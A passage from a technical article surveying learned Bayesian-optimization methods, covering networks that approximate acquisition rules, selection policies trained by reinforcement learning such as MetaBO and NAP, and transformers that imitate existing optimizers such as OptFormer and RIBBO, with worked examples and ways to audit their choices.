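Multiplying the variance by $N/(N-t)$ corrects this particular error. Using more past tasks also reduces it, and with 50 of them the variance at the fifth experiment is only 10 percent too small. The theorem doesn't cover every case. In one example, Wang and colleagues got a useful surrogate from only three past functions, because each had 200 measurements and the kernel treated all regions alike. PFNs have a different weakness, for which no simple correction is known. According to the 2023 paper by Müller and colleagues, they tend to predict worse on data that are very unlikely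 under the prior, and Gaussian processes have this problem to a lesser degree.

### Training a network to approximate entropy search

PFNs4BO also contains an early example of an approximated rule, the *knowledge gradient*, which scores an experiment by the average amount its result would raise the surrogate's highest predicted mean. Computing this score usually requires simulating many possible results and searching for the new highest mean after each. The researchers instead trained a PFN to output the score directly, and it outperformed EI on four search spaces with few quantities.

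Entropy search is a harder target. *α-PFN* moves the sampling that standard software relies on into training, which has four steps.

1. **Functions with known peaks.** The researchers draw about 90 million functions from a Gaussian-process prior and search each one numerically for its highest point. This preparation took about 40,000 processor-hours.
2. **A base network.** They train a PFN to predict the result $y$ of an experiment $x$ from the data $D$, sometimes with a hint $I$ about the function's peak. The hint can be the peak's location, its height, both or neither.
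3. **Targets.** For each simulated dataset and candidate, the base network makes one prediction without a hint and another with the true peak as the hint. The target is the difference between their entropies, $H(q(y \mid D, x)) - H(q(y \mid D, x, I))$, which measures how much the hint narrows the prediction.
4. **A score network.** A separate PFN learns to predict this target from $D$ and $x$ alone, without the hint.

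In a real optimization, the score network's mean output replaces the entropy-search score. Ordinary software still searches for the candidate with the highest score.

To see why the output approximates entropy search, suppose the functions that fit the data come in two equally common types. For one type, the hint halves the spread of a bell-curve prediction at $x$, which is a gain of one bit of information. For the other, the hint changes nothing. The score network's inputs, $D$ and $x$, don't distinguish the two types, so its best prediction has a mean of 0.5 bits. Entropy search scores $x$ by the same average, taken over all the places where the peak might be. Hints about the peak's location, its height or both give the predictive, max-value and joint versions of entropy search, and the researchers trained a score network for each. The proof assumes that the base network is exact, but any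 errors it makes carry over into the targets.

The researchers compared the score networks with standard software for the same three versions. Total computing time fell from 49 minutes to 30 in the least favorable case (a factor of 1.6) and from 100 minutes to 1.4 in the most favorable (a factor of 72). The researchers caution that these ratios depend on settings such as how many samples the standard software draws. The time saved matters mainly when experiments are quick. The 100 minutes covered 50 experiments, and two minutes per choice makes little difference to a laboratory whose films take hours to grow.

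The paper mostly compares the quality of the choices by *inference regret*, the gap between the true optimum and the setting that the surrogate predicts to be best, whether or not that setting has been tested. The networks often came close to the standard methods. All three did better on a six-variable test function, but the max-value and joint versions did worse on a four-variable one. On real tuning tasks, the joint version did best overall, while the max-value version often did worse than its standard counterpart.

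The training datasets had at most 6 quantities and 49 results each, but many of these tests were larger, with up to 16 quantities and 100 experiments. When the researchers raised the measurement noise well above the usual training level, the networks got worse at about the same rate as the standard methods. Still, the paper concludes that the match is less reliable for functions unlike those in training. It also notes that plain EI performed strongly, especially on one group of tuning tasks, so a faster entropy search was not necessarily the best option there.

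### Measuring the error in a score

An approximated rule has a known target, so its scores can be right or wrong. Suppose the score network assigns a candidate 0.9 bits of expected information gain. With a Gaussian-process surrogate and a small grid of recipes, a computer can calculate the true value to any desired precision by drawing enough functions from the surrogate. If that value is 0.5 bits, the network's score is 0.4 bits too high, however the experiment turns out. Any negative score must be wrong, because expected information gain is never below zero.

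Regret is a less direct test, since two rules can rank candidates differently and still end with the same regret. The network can also disagree with standard software without being wrong, because they estimate slightly different quantities. Standard methods compute a score under each plausible setting of the surrogate, then average the scores. The network's training data already mix those settings, so it estimates a single score for the averaged model.

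MALIBO, from Pan, Falkner and colleagues (2024), in *MALIBO*, is a borderline case. It has no surrogate, and uses past tasks to train a classifier that separates good results from the rest. The training loss gives a good result more weight the further it beats a threshold. If the average improvement over the threshold at recipe $x$ is $a$, counting failures as zero, then the loss is lowest when the classifier's output $C$ satisfies

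$$\frac{C}{1 - C} = a$$

Ranking recipes by $C$ is therefore the same as ranking them by expected improvement over that threshold. This target is explicit in the loss function. But calculating $a$ for an untried recipe requires a distribution of possible results, which MALIBO doesn't produce, so an auditor would need a separate surrogate to check the score.

A policy trained on reward has no formula for its scores. MetaBO's training favors whatever scores lead to low regret, so when MetaBO ranks candidate A above candidate B, there is no correct score to check either one against. Geminiani and Klein point out that such networks learn from reward because nobody knows which experiment in real data was the best one to run. Researchers can measure how well the policy performs across many tasks, but one disappointing experiment might be a bad choice or bad luck. They could compare the policy's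 choices with the best plan for the whole budget, but that plan can rarely be computed.

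## Selection policies trained by reinforcement learning

Planning even two experiments ahead is often computationally intractable, according to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026). Reinforcement learning moves most of the planning to a training phase. A network chooses experiments in many simulated optimizations, and the training software adjusts it to favor choices that turned out well. During a real optimization, the network only has to score the candidates.

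### How MetaBO works

MetaBO keeps the Gaussian-process surrogate and replaces only the formula. For each candidate $x$, a small network outputs one score:

$$\alpha_\theta(x) = \alpha_\theta\big[\mu_t(x),\, \sigma_t(x),\, x,\, t,\, T\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $t$ is the number of the current experiment and $T$ is the total budget. Expected improvement (EI) gives equal scores to two candidates with equal predictions, regardless of location. Because MetaBO's network also receives the location $x$, it can learn that good settings in this family of tasks tend to lie in a particular region. It does not receive the incumbent, so it can't reproduce EI exactly.

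Training repeats the following steps.

1. The software draws a function from the training tasks and fixes a budget.
2. The surrogate computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for a set of candidates, and the network scores each candidate separately.
3. The software treats the scores as *logits*, which means that a candidate's probability is proportional to $e^{\alpha_\theta(x)}$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. It draws one candidate at random with these probabilities.
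4. It evaluates the function there, updates the surrogate and gives a reward of $-R_t$, where $R_t$ is the simple regret so far. The run continues until the budget is spent.
5. After a batch of runs, an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) adjusts the weights.

PPO compares the reward that follows each choice with a second network's prediction of how much reward the rest of a run usually brings, given only $t$ and $T$. If the reward exceeds the prediction, PPO makes the choice more likely, and otherwise less likely. It also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, which keeps a few lucky runs from changing the policy drastically.

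The quantity that training tries to maximize is the discounted sum of rewards over the run:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t, \qquad r_t = -R_t, \quad \gamma = 0.98$$

On problems with a known optimum, Volpp and colleagues used $-\log_{10} R_t$ as the reward instead, so that cutting regret from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the reward as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1. Where the optimum was unknown, they approximated it, for example by searching a grid. This is practical because the training functions take little compute to evaluate. To tune a controller for a real pendulum, they trained on simulated pendulums whose lengths and masses were within 25 percent of the measured ones.

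MetaBO uses the random draw only during training. Afterward, it evaluates the candidate with the highest score, as a laboratory would with a hand-written rule.

### The Rhino tasks

To find out what kinds of search the network can learn, Volpp and colleagues built two families of one-dimensional functions, Rhino-1 and Rhino-2. A Rhino-2 function has a wide bump and a sharp peak:

$$f(x) = h\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-0.2)^2}{2 \times 0.1^2}\right) + 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-h)^2}{2 \times 0.01^2}\right) - 1$$

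The number $h$ varies by task between 0.6 and 0.9. It sets the location of the peak and the height of the bump, which is always at $x = 0.2$. An experiment at 0.2 returns $h - 1$. If the result is −0.25, then $h$ is 0.75, and a second experiment at 0.75 hits the peak, where the function reaches 1.0. A random guess between 0.6 and 0.9 has only about a 7 percent chance of landing within 0.01 of the peak.

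The trained policy found this strategy. In each of the three runs plotted in the paper, it started near 0.2 and used the result to find the peak. The paper calls the first experiment non-greedy because it can't hit the peak and serves to identify the function.

The network's inputs help explain this. Before any data arrive, the surrogate makes the same prediction everywhere, so only the location input can lead the network to place the first experiment at 0.2. The second choice is harder to explain because MetaBO's network never receives the observations, only the surrogate's statistics at each candidate, as Geminiani and Klein point out.

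Those statistics still contain the information. If the surrogate has a prior mean of zero and a lengthscale of 0.3, a result of −0.25 at $x = 0.2$ gives a posterior mean of −0.047 at 0.75 and −0.081 at 0.65. If the peak were at 0.65, the first result would have been −0.35 and the posterior mean at 0.65 would be −0.114. A network that has learned which mean goes with a peak at each location can therefore score 0.75 high and 0.65 low, even though the surrogate itself doesn't predict a peak at 0.75.

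So the policy learned a regularity of the task family and used one result to exploit it. It is much less clear whether it also learned to give up immediate reward for later reward. Averaged over all values of $h$, an experiment at 0.2 returns −0.25, while a guess between 0.6 and 0.9 returns about −0.83 because it nearly always misses the peak. A policy that used knowledge of the task family to maximize only the expected next result would therefore also start at 0.2, and its second experiment would be the same too. It would also start at 0.2 with the logarithmic reward.

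Rhino-1 has a similar problem. Each task has a wide bump and a sharp peak a fixed distance apart, and the two shift together from task to task. The average result is about 0.30 at $x = 0.3$, where the wide bumps overlap most, and no location averages more than about 0.32, so starting at $x = 0.3$ gives up at most about 0.02 on average.

Rhino-2 would be a better test if the bump were a dip of depth $h$. An experiment at 0.2 would then reveal just as much but return −1.75 on average, far worse than a guess. A policy that still started there would be giving up immediate reward to gain information.

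On three more complex standard test functions, randomly shifted and rescaled, MetaBO began with higher regret than TAF, a method that combines EI with predictions from past tasks. MetaBO then had lower regret than TAF for much of the run. Volpp and colleagues suggest that MetaBO uses its first few experiments to identify the function. That would explain the pattern, but so would a poor first guess followed by a better search.

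They also built two simple competitors to test whether MetaBO had merely learned where good points usually lie and combined that with an ordinary rule. One adds a bonus near the best points of 50 past tasks to the upper confidence bound. The other sometimes tries one of those best points and otherwise uses EI. MetaBO beat both on the three standard functions, even though the researchers had tuned the competitors on the test functions themselves. They did not run these competitors on the Rhino tasks, where the evidence is three plotted runs for each family.

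### Adapting the rule to a new kind of function

MetaBO works best on tasks like those it trained on. FSAF, the system in *Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, starts with general training on functions drawn from Gaussian processes, then uses a small amount of data from related tasks to adjust its weights to a new kind of task.

FSAF's network receives the mean, the uncertainty, the incumbent and the fraction of the budget used, $t/T$. It does not receive the location, so the same network can handle any number of adjustable quantities. Its score is an estimate of a *Q-value*, the total discounted reward that would follow from running this experiment now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Training pushes the scores toward consistency with

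$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big]$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the experiment, $r$ its reward, and $s'$ the situation that results.

An FSAF score therefore has a defined target, unlike a MetaBO score. But computing that target is as hard as finding the best plan for the remaining budget, so the definition helps an auditor little in practice.

The researchers first combined ordinary Q-learning with *model-agnostic meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. This version beat EI on the training functions but did much worse than EI on test functions. FSAF instead trains five networks together, as samples from a distribution over possible rules, and pulls all five toward the choices of a hand-written rule such as EI. A single network did about as well in training but worse on test functions. Without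 the hand-written rule, training was slower at first and less stable.

The adaptation step changes FSAF's weights, so FSAF does not adapt in-context. The paper reports that FSAF does not always perform satisfactorily without this step.

### Learning without a Gaussian process

*End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes* (Maraval, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) presents NAP, a method that drops the surrogate. A transformer takes in all the past results, the step number, the budget and the candidates, and outputs a score for each candidate. A candidate's score does not depend on the order of the past results or on the other candidates. As in MetaBO, training turns the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights with PPO, and at test time the method picks the candidate with the highest score.

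Maraval and colleagues found at first that training was very unstable and the network learned little. They traced part of the problem to the reward, which at each step is the best result so far. It changes only when an experiment sets a new record, and an untrained policy sets few records. They prove that if the policy picks points at random, the expected number of records in a run of $T$ experiments grows only as $\log T$.

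Their proof counts cycles in permutations, but there is a shorter argument. After $t$ random experiments, each of the $t$ results is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one is a record with probability $1/t$. The expected number of records is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T} \approx \log T + 0.58$$

NAP was trained on runs of 24 experiments, which contain about 3.8 records on average, while a run of 100 contains about 5.2. Longer runs therefore take much more computation to simulate but add few records to train on.

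Maraval and colleagues point out that the problem can get worse as the policy improves, because a nearly optimal policy finds the best point within a few experiments and no later experiment can improve on it.

MetaBO trained successfully with a reward very similar to NAP's. This is probably because its surrogate supplies predictions, so its network of roughly 120,000 weights only has to turn them into scores. NAP has about 15 million weights and must also learn to interpret raw data.

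The researchers' answer was a second training task, or *auxiliary loss*. The same transformer also predicts results that the software has hidden from it, much as a prior-data fitted network (PFN) does. Training maximizes

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, D)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted reward, $D$ is the visible data, $y$ is the hidden result at $x$, and $\lambda$ is 1. Every hidden result gives the network something to learn from, whether or not it is a record. The software draws these examples at random from the whole dataset, since the policy's own runs become less varied as it improves.

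Maraval and colleagues tuned six settings of a learning algorithm on 15 unseen datasets. NAP reached lower regret than a version without the auxiliary loss. It also beat a version that learned to predict first and then froze the predictive part before learning to choose, and one that used a similar transformer for predictions and EI for the choice. On this benchmark, learning to choose improved results beyond learning to predict alone.

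When training datasets are small, the researchers still fit Gaussian processes to them and sample extra data from the fitted models. NAP also needs a new network for each set of input variables.

Later systems also combine a choice with a prediction. PABBO, which learns from comparisons between pairs of options instead of numerical results, uses an auxiliary prediction loss to stabilize training, according to *Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025). Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski (*In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback*, 2026) give the network an additional input, which is easily obtained but possibly wrong feedback on every candidate from an expert or a simulator. In one of their test problems, a chemical reactor, the feedback becomes misleading late in the search.

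The FICBO network trains on synthetic tasks in which the opinions range from very informative to misleading, and the reward is the discounted improvement over the run. It must infer from the results so far how much to rely on the source. Instead of using the learned selection policy, a user can also feed the network's predictions into EI or another hand-written rule and run the candidate it selects.

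### Several objectives at once

Laboratories often have more than one objective, such as growing a film that is high-quality and growing it quickly. No single film may be best at both, so the aim is to find the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which any alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another. A common measure of progress is the *hypervolume*. With two objectives, this is the area containing all points that are better than a fixed reference point on both objectives but worse than at least one result found so far.

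*BOFormer* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that inputs like FSAF's are not enough when there are several objectives. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a new film will score 3 on each of two objectives, and the best score so far is 4 on each. If the best scores came from two films, at (4, 1) and (1, 4), the new film would add 4 units of area to the existing 7. If they came from a single film at (4, 4), it would add nothing. The predictions and best scores are identical in the two cases, so a network that receives only these must assign the new film the same value in both.

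BOFormer is a transformer that estimates Q-values from the history of the run. For each past experiment, the history contains the surrogate's predictions, the best scores at the time, the reward and an earlier Q-value estimate. The reward is the gain in hypervolume divided by the remaining gap, so the same gain produces a larger reward late in the search. Versions with a longer history did better than one limited to the current step.

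BOFormer's advantage over an extended FSAF without the history varied widely. On two synthetic problems with many local peaks or curved valleys, BOFormer reached hypervolumes of 0.59 and 0.74, compared with 0.44 and 0.48 for FSAF. On five problems that involved tuning 3D-reconstruction software, the two methods were within 1 percent of each other and FSAF was ahead on one, so the history made little difference there. Hand-written or evolutionary methods scored higher than BOFormer on four of the seven synthetic problems.

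### What makes a policy look ahead

Suppose the thin-film laboratory's best film is 0.5 short of the optimum. A safe recipe would cut regret to 0.4 but provide no new information. A probe would produce a poor film but show where to look, so the next experiment would cut regret to 0.1. If there are no further improvements, the total undiscounted regret over the rest of the run is as follows.

| Experiments left | Safe recipe | Probe | Better choice |
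|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Safe recipe |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Probe |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.4 | Probe |

The probe can be better than the safe recipe only because the reward is summed over the run. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With two experiments left, the probe is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one third. At $\gamma = 0$, the safe recipe is always better, and training would favor a myopic policy. Volpp and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.98$ throughout for MetaBO, so regret at the 30th experiment still counts 56 percent as much as regret at the first. Training a second version with $\gamma = 0$ would show how much of MetaBO's behavior depends on later rewards.

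The network also needs the remaining budget as an input. The predictions are the same in every row of the table, but the right choice changes when only one experiment is left, and a network without this input would have to make the same choice in each row. FSAF and BOFormer receive only the fraction $t/T$, which is the same for experiment 9 of 10 as for experiment 90 of 100. This does no harm if training covers only one budget. Otherwise, the network can't determine from the fraction alone whether enough experiments remain to use the result of a probe.

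The form of the reward also affects how patient the policy should be. MetaBO's reward penalizes regret at every step, so reaching a good result at experiment 3 earns more than reaching it at experiment 30. Fu, Fu and Ni (2026), in *CAP*, reward each improvement once and do not discount. If $b_t$ is the best value after $t$ experiments, on a problem where lower is better, the rewards over $H$ experiments add up to

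$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{b_t - b_{t+1}}{C} = \frac{b_0 - b_H}{C}$$

where $C$ is a fixed scale for each training function. Only the final result counts, as it does for most laboratories, so this reward doesn't penalize an early probe.

CAP is meant for cases where the only training data are records of a few past tasks. These records don't include results for untried settings, so CAP fits a statistical model to them and samples complete functions from it, which the policy can evaluate at any setting during training. With 20 past tasks per family, CAP had the best median final result on six of seven benchmarks, and FSAF had the best on the other.

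However, part of CAP's training favors short-term gains. The practice functions take little compute to evaluate, so the software labels the candidates with the best immediate results at each step and also trains the policy to favor them. Fu and colleagues state that these labels don't measure a query's long-term information value. In the thin-film example, this training would favor the safe recipe even with ten experiments left. Training FSAF's policy to act more like EI has a similar effect, because EI is myopic. NAP's auxiliary loss rewards only accurate predictions, so it doesn't directly favor either recipe.

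Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward looking ahead at all. Guo, Pan and Zhai (2025), in *GRPOformer*, train a transformer that proposes a group of machine-learning settings at each step. Their method, *group relative policy optimization*, needs no second network to predict future reward. It judges proposal $k$ by its advantage $A_k$, which is its own result $r_k$ minus the group's average $\bar{r}$:

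$$A_k = r_k - \bar{r}$$

If three settings reach accuracies of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, training makes the first less likely to be chosen and the third more likely. As written, the formula gives the first setting no credit if its poor result helped the network find a much better setting in the next round, so it would penalize useful exploration.

GRPOformer still did well, beating random search on 34 of 36 tuning problems, compared with 30 when Guo and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning. Its average rank among five methods was 1.81, only slightly better than the 1.92 of SBOA, a search heuristic modeled on the behavior of secretary birds. A policy can apparently do well on problems like these without any incentive to plan, so good performance alone is weak evidence that a learned policy looks ahead.

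## Transformers trained to imitate existing optimizers

A network can also learn from existing optimizers how to choose experiments. *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version of this idea, using a recurrent network. At each step, the network takes in the last experiment and its result, updates its memory of earlier ones and outputs the next experiment directly.

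The network was trained on functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process. The researchers could calculate these functions' slopes, so they could also calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would affect a whole run. One version was rewarded at each step for the expected improvement (EI) of the experiment it chose, which Chen and colleagues describe as distilling the EI formula into the network. In a one-dimensional example, this version searched more like Spearmint, a standard Bayesian optimization package, than the other versions did. For runs of up to 100 experiments, the length used in training, the networks roughly matched Spearmint and two other packages, and ran about 10,000 times faster than Spearmint. But the researchers had to train a separate network for each number of input variables, and training on much longer runs was difficult.

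A model trained with expected improvement (EI) as its reward doesn't necessarily learn to imitate EI. EI is the average improvement from one experiment, so if measurements are noise-free, the EI scores in a run add up, on average, to the improvement over the whole run. Training on that sum can therefore favor a low-EI experiment that leads to better ones later, which an optimizer that always picks the highest EI would never choose. The researchers also trained a version on the observed improvements, and the two versions performed almost equally well on standard test functions.

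### OptFormer: optimization runs as text

*Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers* (Chen, Song et al., 2022) introduced OptFormer, a 250-million-parameter transformer trained on records of other optimizers' runs. It processes each run as text, so one network can handle tasks with different numbers and types of hyperparameters.

1. A header gives the title of the task, the measure to optimize, the name and range of each setting, and the name of the algorithm that chose the experiments.
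2. Software converts each numerical setting to one of 1,000 levels. For a furnace that runs from 500 to 900 °C, 718 °C becomes 545, and neighboring levels are 0.4 degrees apart. Results become levels in the same way.
3. The experiments follow in order, each written as its settings and then its result.
4. Training adjusts the weights to predict each setting and result from everything before it.

If $m$ is the header and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the items that follow, training minimizes

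$$-\sum_n \log P(s_n \mid m, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})$$

The same network learns a selection policy by predicting which setting the recorded algorithm tried next, and a surrogate by predicting how the experiment turned out.

The training data included about 750,000 tuning studies from Vizier, Google's internal optimization service, with an average of 300 experiments each. The researchers also generated about 20 million runs on two public benchmarks, HPO-B and BBOB, with seven algorithms: grid search, shuffled grid search, random search, hill climbing, two population-based methods (regularized evolution and Eagle Strategy), and Vizier's version of the upper confidence bound (UCB). Google's records didn't reliably include which algorithm was used in each study, so for those studies the network learned to imitate a mixture of unlabeled algorithms.

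After training, a user picks which algorithm to imitate by writing its name in the header. Chen and colleagues ran the seven original algorithms and their copies on test functions from BBOB, and compared the average and spread of the best result after 100 experiments. Most of the copies matched the originals very closely. *OptFormer*, a Google blog post (Chen and Song, 2022), describes the curves on an unseen function as nearly identical. The copy of Vizier, the most complicated of the seven algorithms, was the least exact and did slightly worse than the original on the Lunacek function.

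### Adding a written rule to the copy

On real tuning tasks, the copy alone performed worse than Vizier but at least as well as a simpler version of UCB. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy trained only to copy can at best match the algorithm it copies. To improve on that algorithm, they had the copy propose 100 candidates, calculated the EI of each from the network's predicted results, and ran the one with the highest EI. With this addition, OptFormer beat every baseline, including Vizier, on both sets of tuning tasks. On HPO-B, the baselines also included HyperBO and FSBO, the two learned surrogates that use a hand-written rule.

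EI depends on good estimates of uncertainty, and OptFormer's were better than those of a Gaussian process. *Expected calibration error* measures the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. On Google's data, it was 1.11 percent for OptFormer and 5.34 percent for the Gaussian process. On HPO-B, it was 1.89 percent for OptFormer and 2.39 percent for the Gaussian process.

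Both the copy and the formula contributed. When the researchers drew the candidates at random, EI still improved on random search but did worse than with candidates from the copy. Probability of improvement, UCB and a form of Thompson sampling also improved on the copy alone, though slightly less than EI did. Removing the descriptive text and the ranges of the settings from the header barely affected the copy alone but made the version with EI significantly worse, so the text apparently matters more for predicting results than for imitating an algorithm.

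An auditor can recompute the 100 expected improvement (EI) scores from the network's predictions and see why one candidate was chosen. But the formula scores only the candidates that the imitating transformer proposes. If the transformer rarely proposes temperatures above 800 °C, the laboratory will rarely try them, even if EI is highest there.

### BBO-Pile

Outside researchers couldn't repeat OptFormer's training because it used Google's private records. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Klein, Rakotoarison et al., 2026) has since introduced BBO-Pile, a public dataset of 557,100 runs. Six optimizers (random search, an evolutionary method and four kinds of Bayesian optimization) each ran 30 times on each of 3,095 tasks, with 100 experiments per run. Two benchmark collections supply 91 percent of the tasks, which limits their variety.

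The researchers trained transformers with 2 million to 80 million weights on these runs, using a text format much like OptFormer's. They left out task names so that the models couldn't overfit to them. Even small models captured the optimizers' general behavior, and larger ones imitated them more closely. The largest model's imitation hardly improved after about a billion tokens of training.

The copies were often close to the originals on new tasks, including some with unfamiliar sets of adjustable quantities. A harder test used a benchmark family absent from training, in which the task is to tune DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts time series. The copies followed the originals less closely there, but the different optimizers remained clearly distinguishable and the final results were comparable. Agreement was also weaker on unfamiliar mathematical test functions, whose values vary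 much more across the search space. Models of every size had difficulty with PD1, a collection of neural-network tuning tasks.

The text format can cause errors because it records each result relative to the best and worst of the whole run, so the first result already contains information about later ones. If the first film is far from the best end of the scale, a much better film must come later. A real laboratory can scale results only against those it has so far, and after two experiments, one film is always at each end of the scale. To reduce this mismatch, Klein and colleagues also trained on runs that they cut to as few as five experiments before rescaling the results.

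### Asking for a better result

If the recordings include weak optimizers, a plain copy learns their mistakes too. RIBBO, from Song, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization*, labels each point in a recorded run with its *regret-to-go*, the total regret of the experiments still to come:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} (y^* - y_{t'})$$

Here $y^*$ is the best possible result and $y_{t'}$ is the result of experiment $t'$. The network learns to predict the next experiment from the history and these labels. To get good experiments, the user sets the latest label to zero, which amounts to asking for a run with no further regret.

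Bayes' rule shows why this can help. If $h$ is the history and the network learns the recorded choices perfectly, then

$$P(x \mid h, R) \propto P(x \mid h)\; P(R \mid h, x)$$

The first factor is how often the recorded optimizers chose $x$, and the second is how often that choice led to regret $R$. Suppose they chose recipes A and B equally often, and low regret followed in 60 percent of the runs with A and 20 percent of those with B. Conditioned on low regret, the network would choose A 75 percent of the time, whereas a plain copy of the optimizers would choose it half the time. If different optimizers do best on different tasks, a network that favors the best one for each task can beat every one of them on average.

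To keep the labels consistent as results arrive, RIBBO adds each new regret to every earlier label and sets the latest label to zero. If the best possible film scores 1.5 and the first three films score 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4, the labels become 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. This calculation requires $y^*$, which a real laboratory would have to estimate. Song and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme that starts from one requested total and subtracts each regret from it. When that total was zero, the labels soon became negative, which never happens in the training data, and performance suffered.

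RIBBO learned from seven algorithms, including random search and Bayesian optimization with EI. It matched or beat the best of them on six of eight problems, even though the best algorithm varied from problem to problem. On one of the other two, planning a rover's path, it came second to Bayesian optimization with EI, which had fewer recordings than the other algorithms because it was slow to run. The researchers also trained a plain imitation model on only the five strongest algorithms. It generally did better than the same kind of model trained on all seven, but RIBBO beat both on every problem except one, which had only three settings to tune.

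Asking for zero regret can favor gambles. Suppose a safe recipe always leads to a future regret of 0.4, while a risky one leads to zero regret 10 percent of the time and 2.0 otherwise, an average of 1.8. By Bayes' rule, a policy asked for zero regret always chooses the risky recipe, because the safe one never leads to zero. A policy trained to minimize average regret would choose the safe recipe. In RIBBO's tests, however, requesting a regret above zero made the results worse, so this problem was probably not severe there.

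Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSHOTOPT*, use a request that is easier to satisfy. They generated 1.6 million functions with 2 to 20 adjustable quantities and ran 12 versions of Bayesian optimization on each, combining six hand-written rules with two kernels. Each run has a single label,

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{b^* - b}{b^* - m}}$$

where $b$ is the best result of the run, $b^*$ is the best result of any of the 12 runs on that function, and $m$ is the median of the random starting results. If these are 1.3, 1.4 and 0.5, the label is 0.33. The network trains on all of the roughly 19 million runs, good and bad, and the labels tell it which are which.

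Requesting $R = 0$ therefore means asking the network to match the best of the 12 versions, and the training data include at least one such run for every function. That run may still have won by a lucky guess. Like OptFormer, ZeroShotOpt uses a written rule to choose from a list of proposed experiments, but its list is much shorter. The network proposes four experiments, and EI, calculated from the network's own predictions, is used to choose one. On synthetic tests, ZeroShotOpt performed about as well as the best of the 12 versions.

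In *Algorithm Modelization*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a network to imitate evolutionary, Bayesian and gradient-based optimizers. They then stop using recordings of those optimizers and adjust the network's weights to improve its results on training functions with known gradients, much as Chen, Hoffman and colleagues did with the recurrent network. Yao and colleagues report that this second stage makes the optimizer stronger. The second stage no longer trains the network to make the choices the original optimizers would make.

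### Planning with imagined experiments

OptFormer predicts both results and future choices, so it can simulate the rest of a run by continuing the text. This takes much less computation than planning with a Gaussian process, which usually requires updating the surrogate and searching again after every simulated result.

Dery, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer*, took 100 candidates from OptFormer and simulated one continuation of each, usually five experiments long. They kept the 50 continuations with the best imagined results, took one experiment from each, and let EI pick among these. They compared three ways of taking the experiment:

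- The first experiment in the continuation, which is the original candidate. This did about the same as OptFormer with EI and no planning.
- The experiment with the best imagined result. This brought a modest improvement on Google's tuning tasks.
- The last experiment in the continuation. This brought a similar improvement.

Only the first option chooses an experiment for what it might lead to. The other two skip to a later experiment without collecting the real results meant to come before it. Dery and colleagues suggest that these options helped partly because they gave EI a more varied set of candidates. If so, the improvement is weak evidence for the value of planning.

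The researchers also tried replacing ordinary EI with the sum of EI over 64 simulated continuations of each candidate, but found no significant gain. They suggest that the candidates may already have reflected enough planning. Planning helped little on BBOB, though they had done only limited tuning there. Looking two to five steps ahead worked best, and looking ten steps ahead made performance worse because each simulated result depends on earlier ones, so errors build up.

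### Does a copy inherit its teacher's transparency?

A laboratory that trusts UCB because people can read its formula may not have the same reason to trust a transformer trained to imitate it. The training data contain only UCB's choices, so the network doesn't necessarily contain the formula. An auditor can recompute UCB's score for any recipe from its mean and uncertainty, but the transformer gives only the probability of proposing each recipe. Even if its choices match UCB's, that doesn't show whether it carries out a similar search internally.

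The original formula can still be used to check the imitator. Suppose laboratory South used an imitator of EI and it proposed 718 °C. Under South's surrogate, the EI at that temperature is 0.13, only 28 percent of the maximum of about 0.47 near 830 °C. An auditor could therefore tell that the imitator had departed from EI before anyone ran the experiment. Imitators are useful partly because they are faster than the originals, so the laboratory might check only a sample of proposals.

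Most of these papers compare the best results over a run. This is a weaker test of imitation than comparing the optimizers' choices, because two optimizers can reach equally good results through very different experiments. Klein and colleagues also compared the choices. They gave the original optimizer and the copy the same 40 results, drew 500 proposals from each, and plotted how often each value of each setting appeared. The distributions became more similar as training progressed.

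Even this comparison can miss errors, because it covers one setting at a time. Suppose the original optimizer always combines high temperatures with short annealing times and low temperatures with long ones. A copy that chose temperature and time independently would produce the same two plots, but half of its recipes could be combinations the original would never propose.

Auditors can also alter the history and see how the proposals change. Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, did this with JEPA-PS, a learned optimizer that doesn't imitate another one. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, its average best score was 411 with the full history and 321 with only the best point so far. Randomly reassigning the past rewards among the experiments cut the score by 37 percent. When the task was driving a car up a hill, neither change had a measurable effect.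 An optimizer can therefore rely on different information in different tasks, so a check on one may not carry over to another.

Shuffling the history of past results can test whether OptFormer copies an algorithm faithfully. Vizier's algorithm applies UCB to a Gaussian process, so its choice shouldn't depend on the order of the results. Regularized evolution discards its oldest candidates, so its choice does depend on the order. If OptFormer copies both faithfully, shuffling should leave its proposals unchanged when the header names Vizier's algorithm, but not when it names regularized evolution. A copy that fails this test isn't using the same information as the original.

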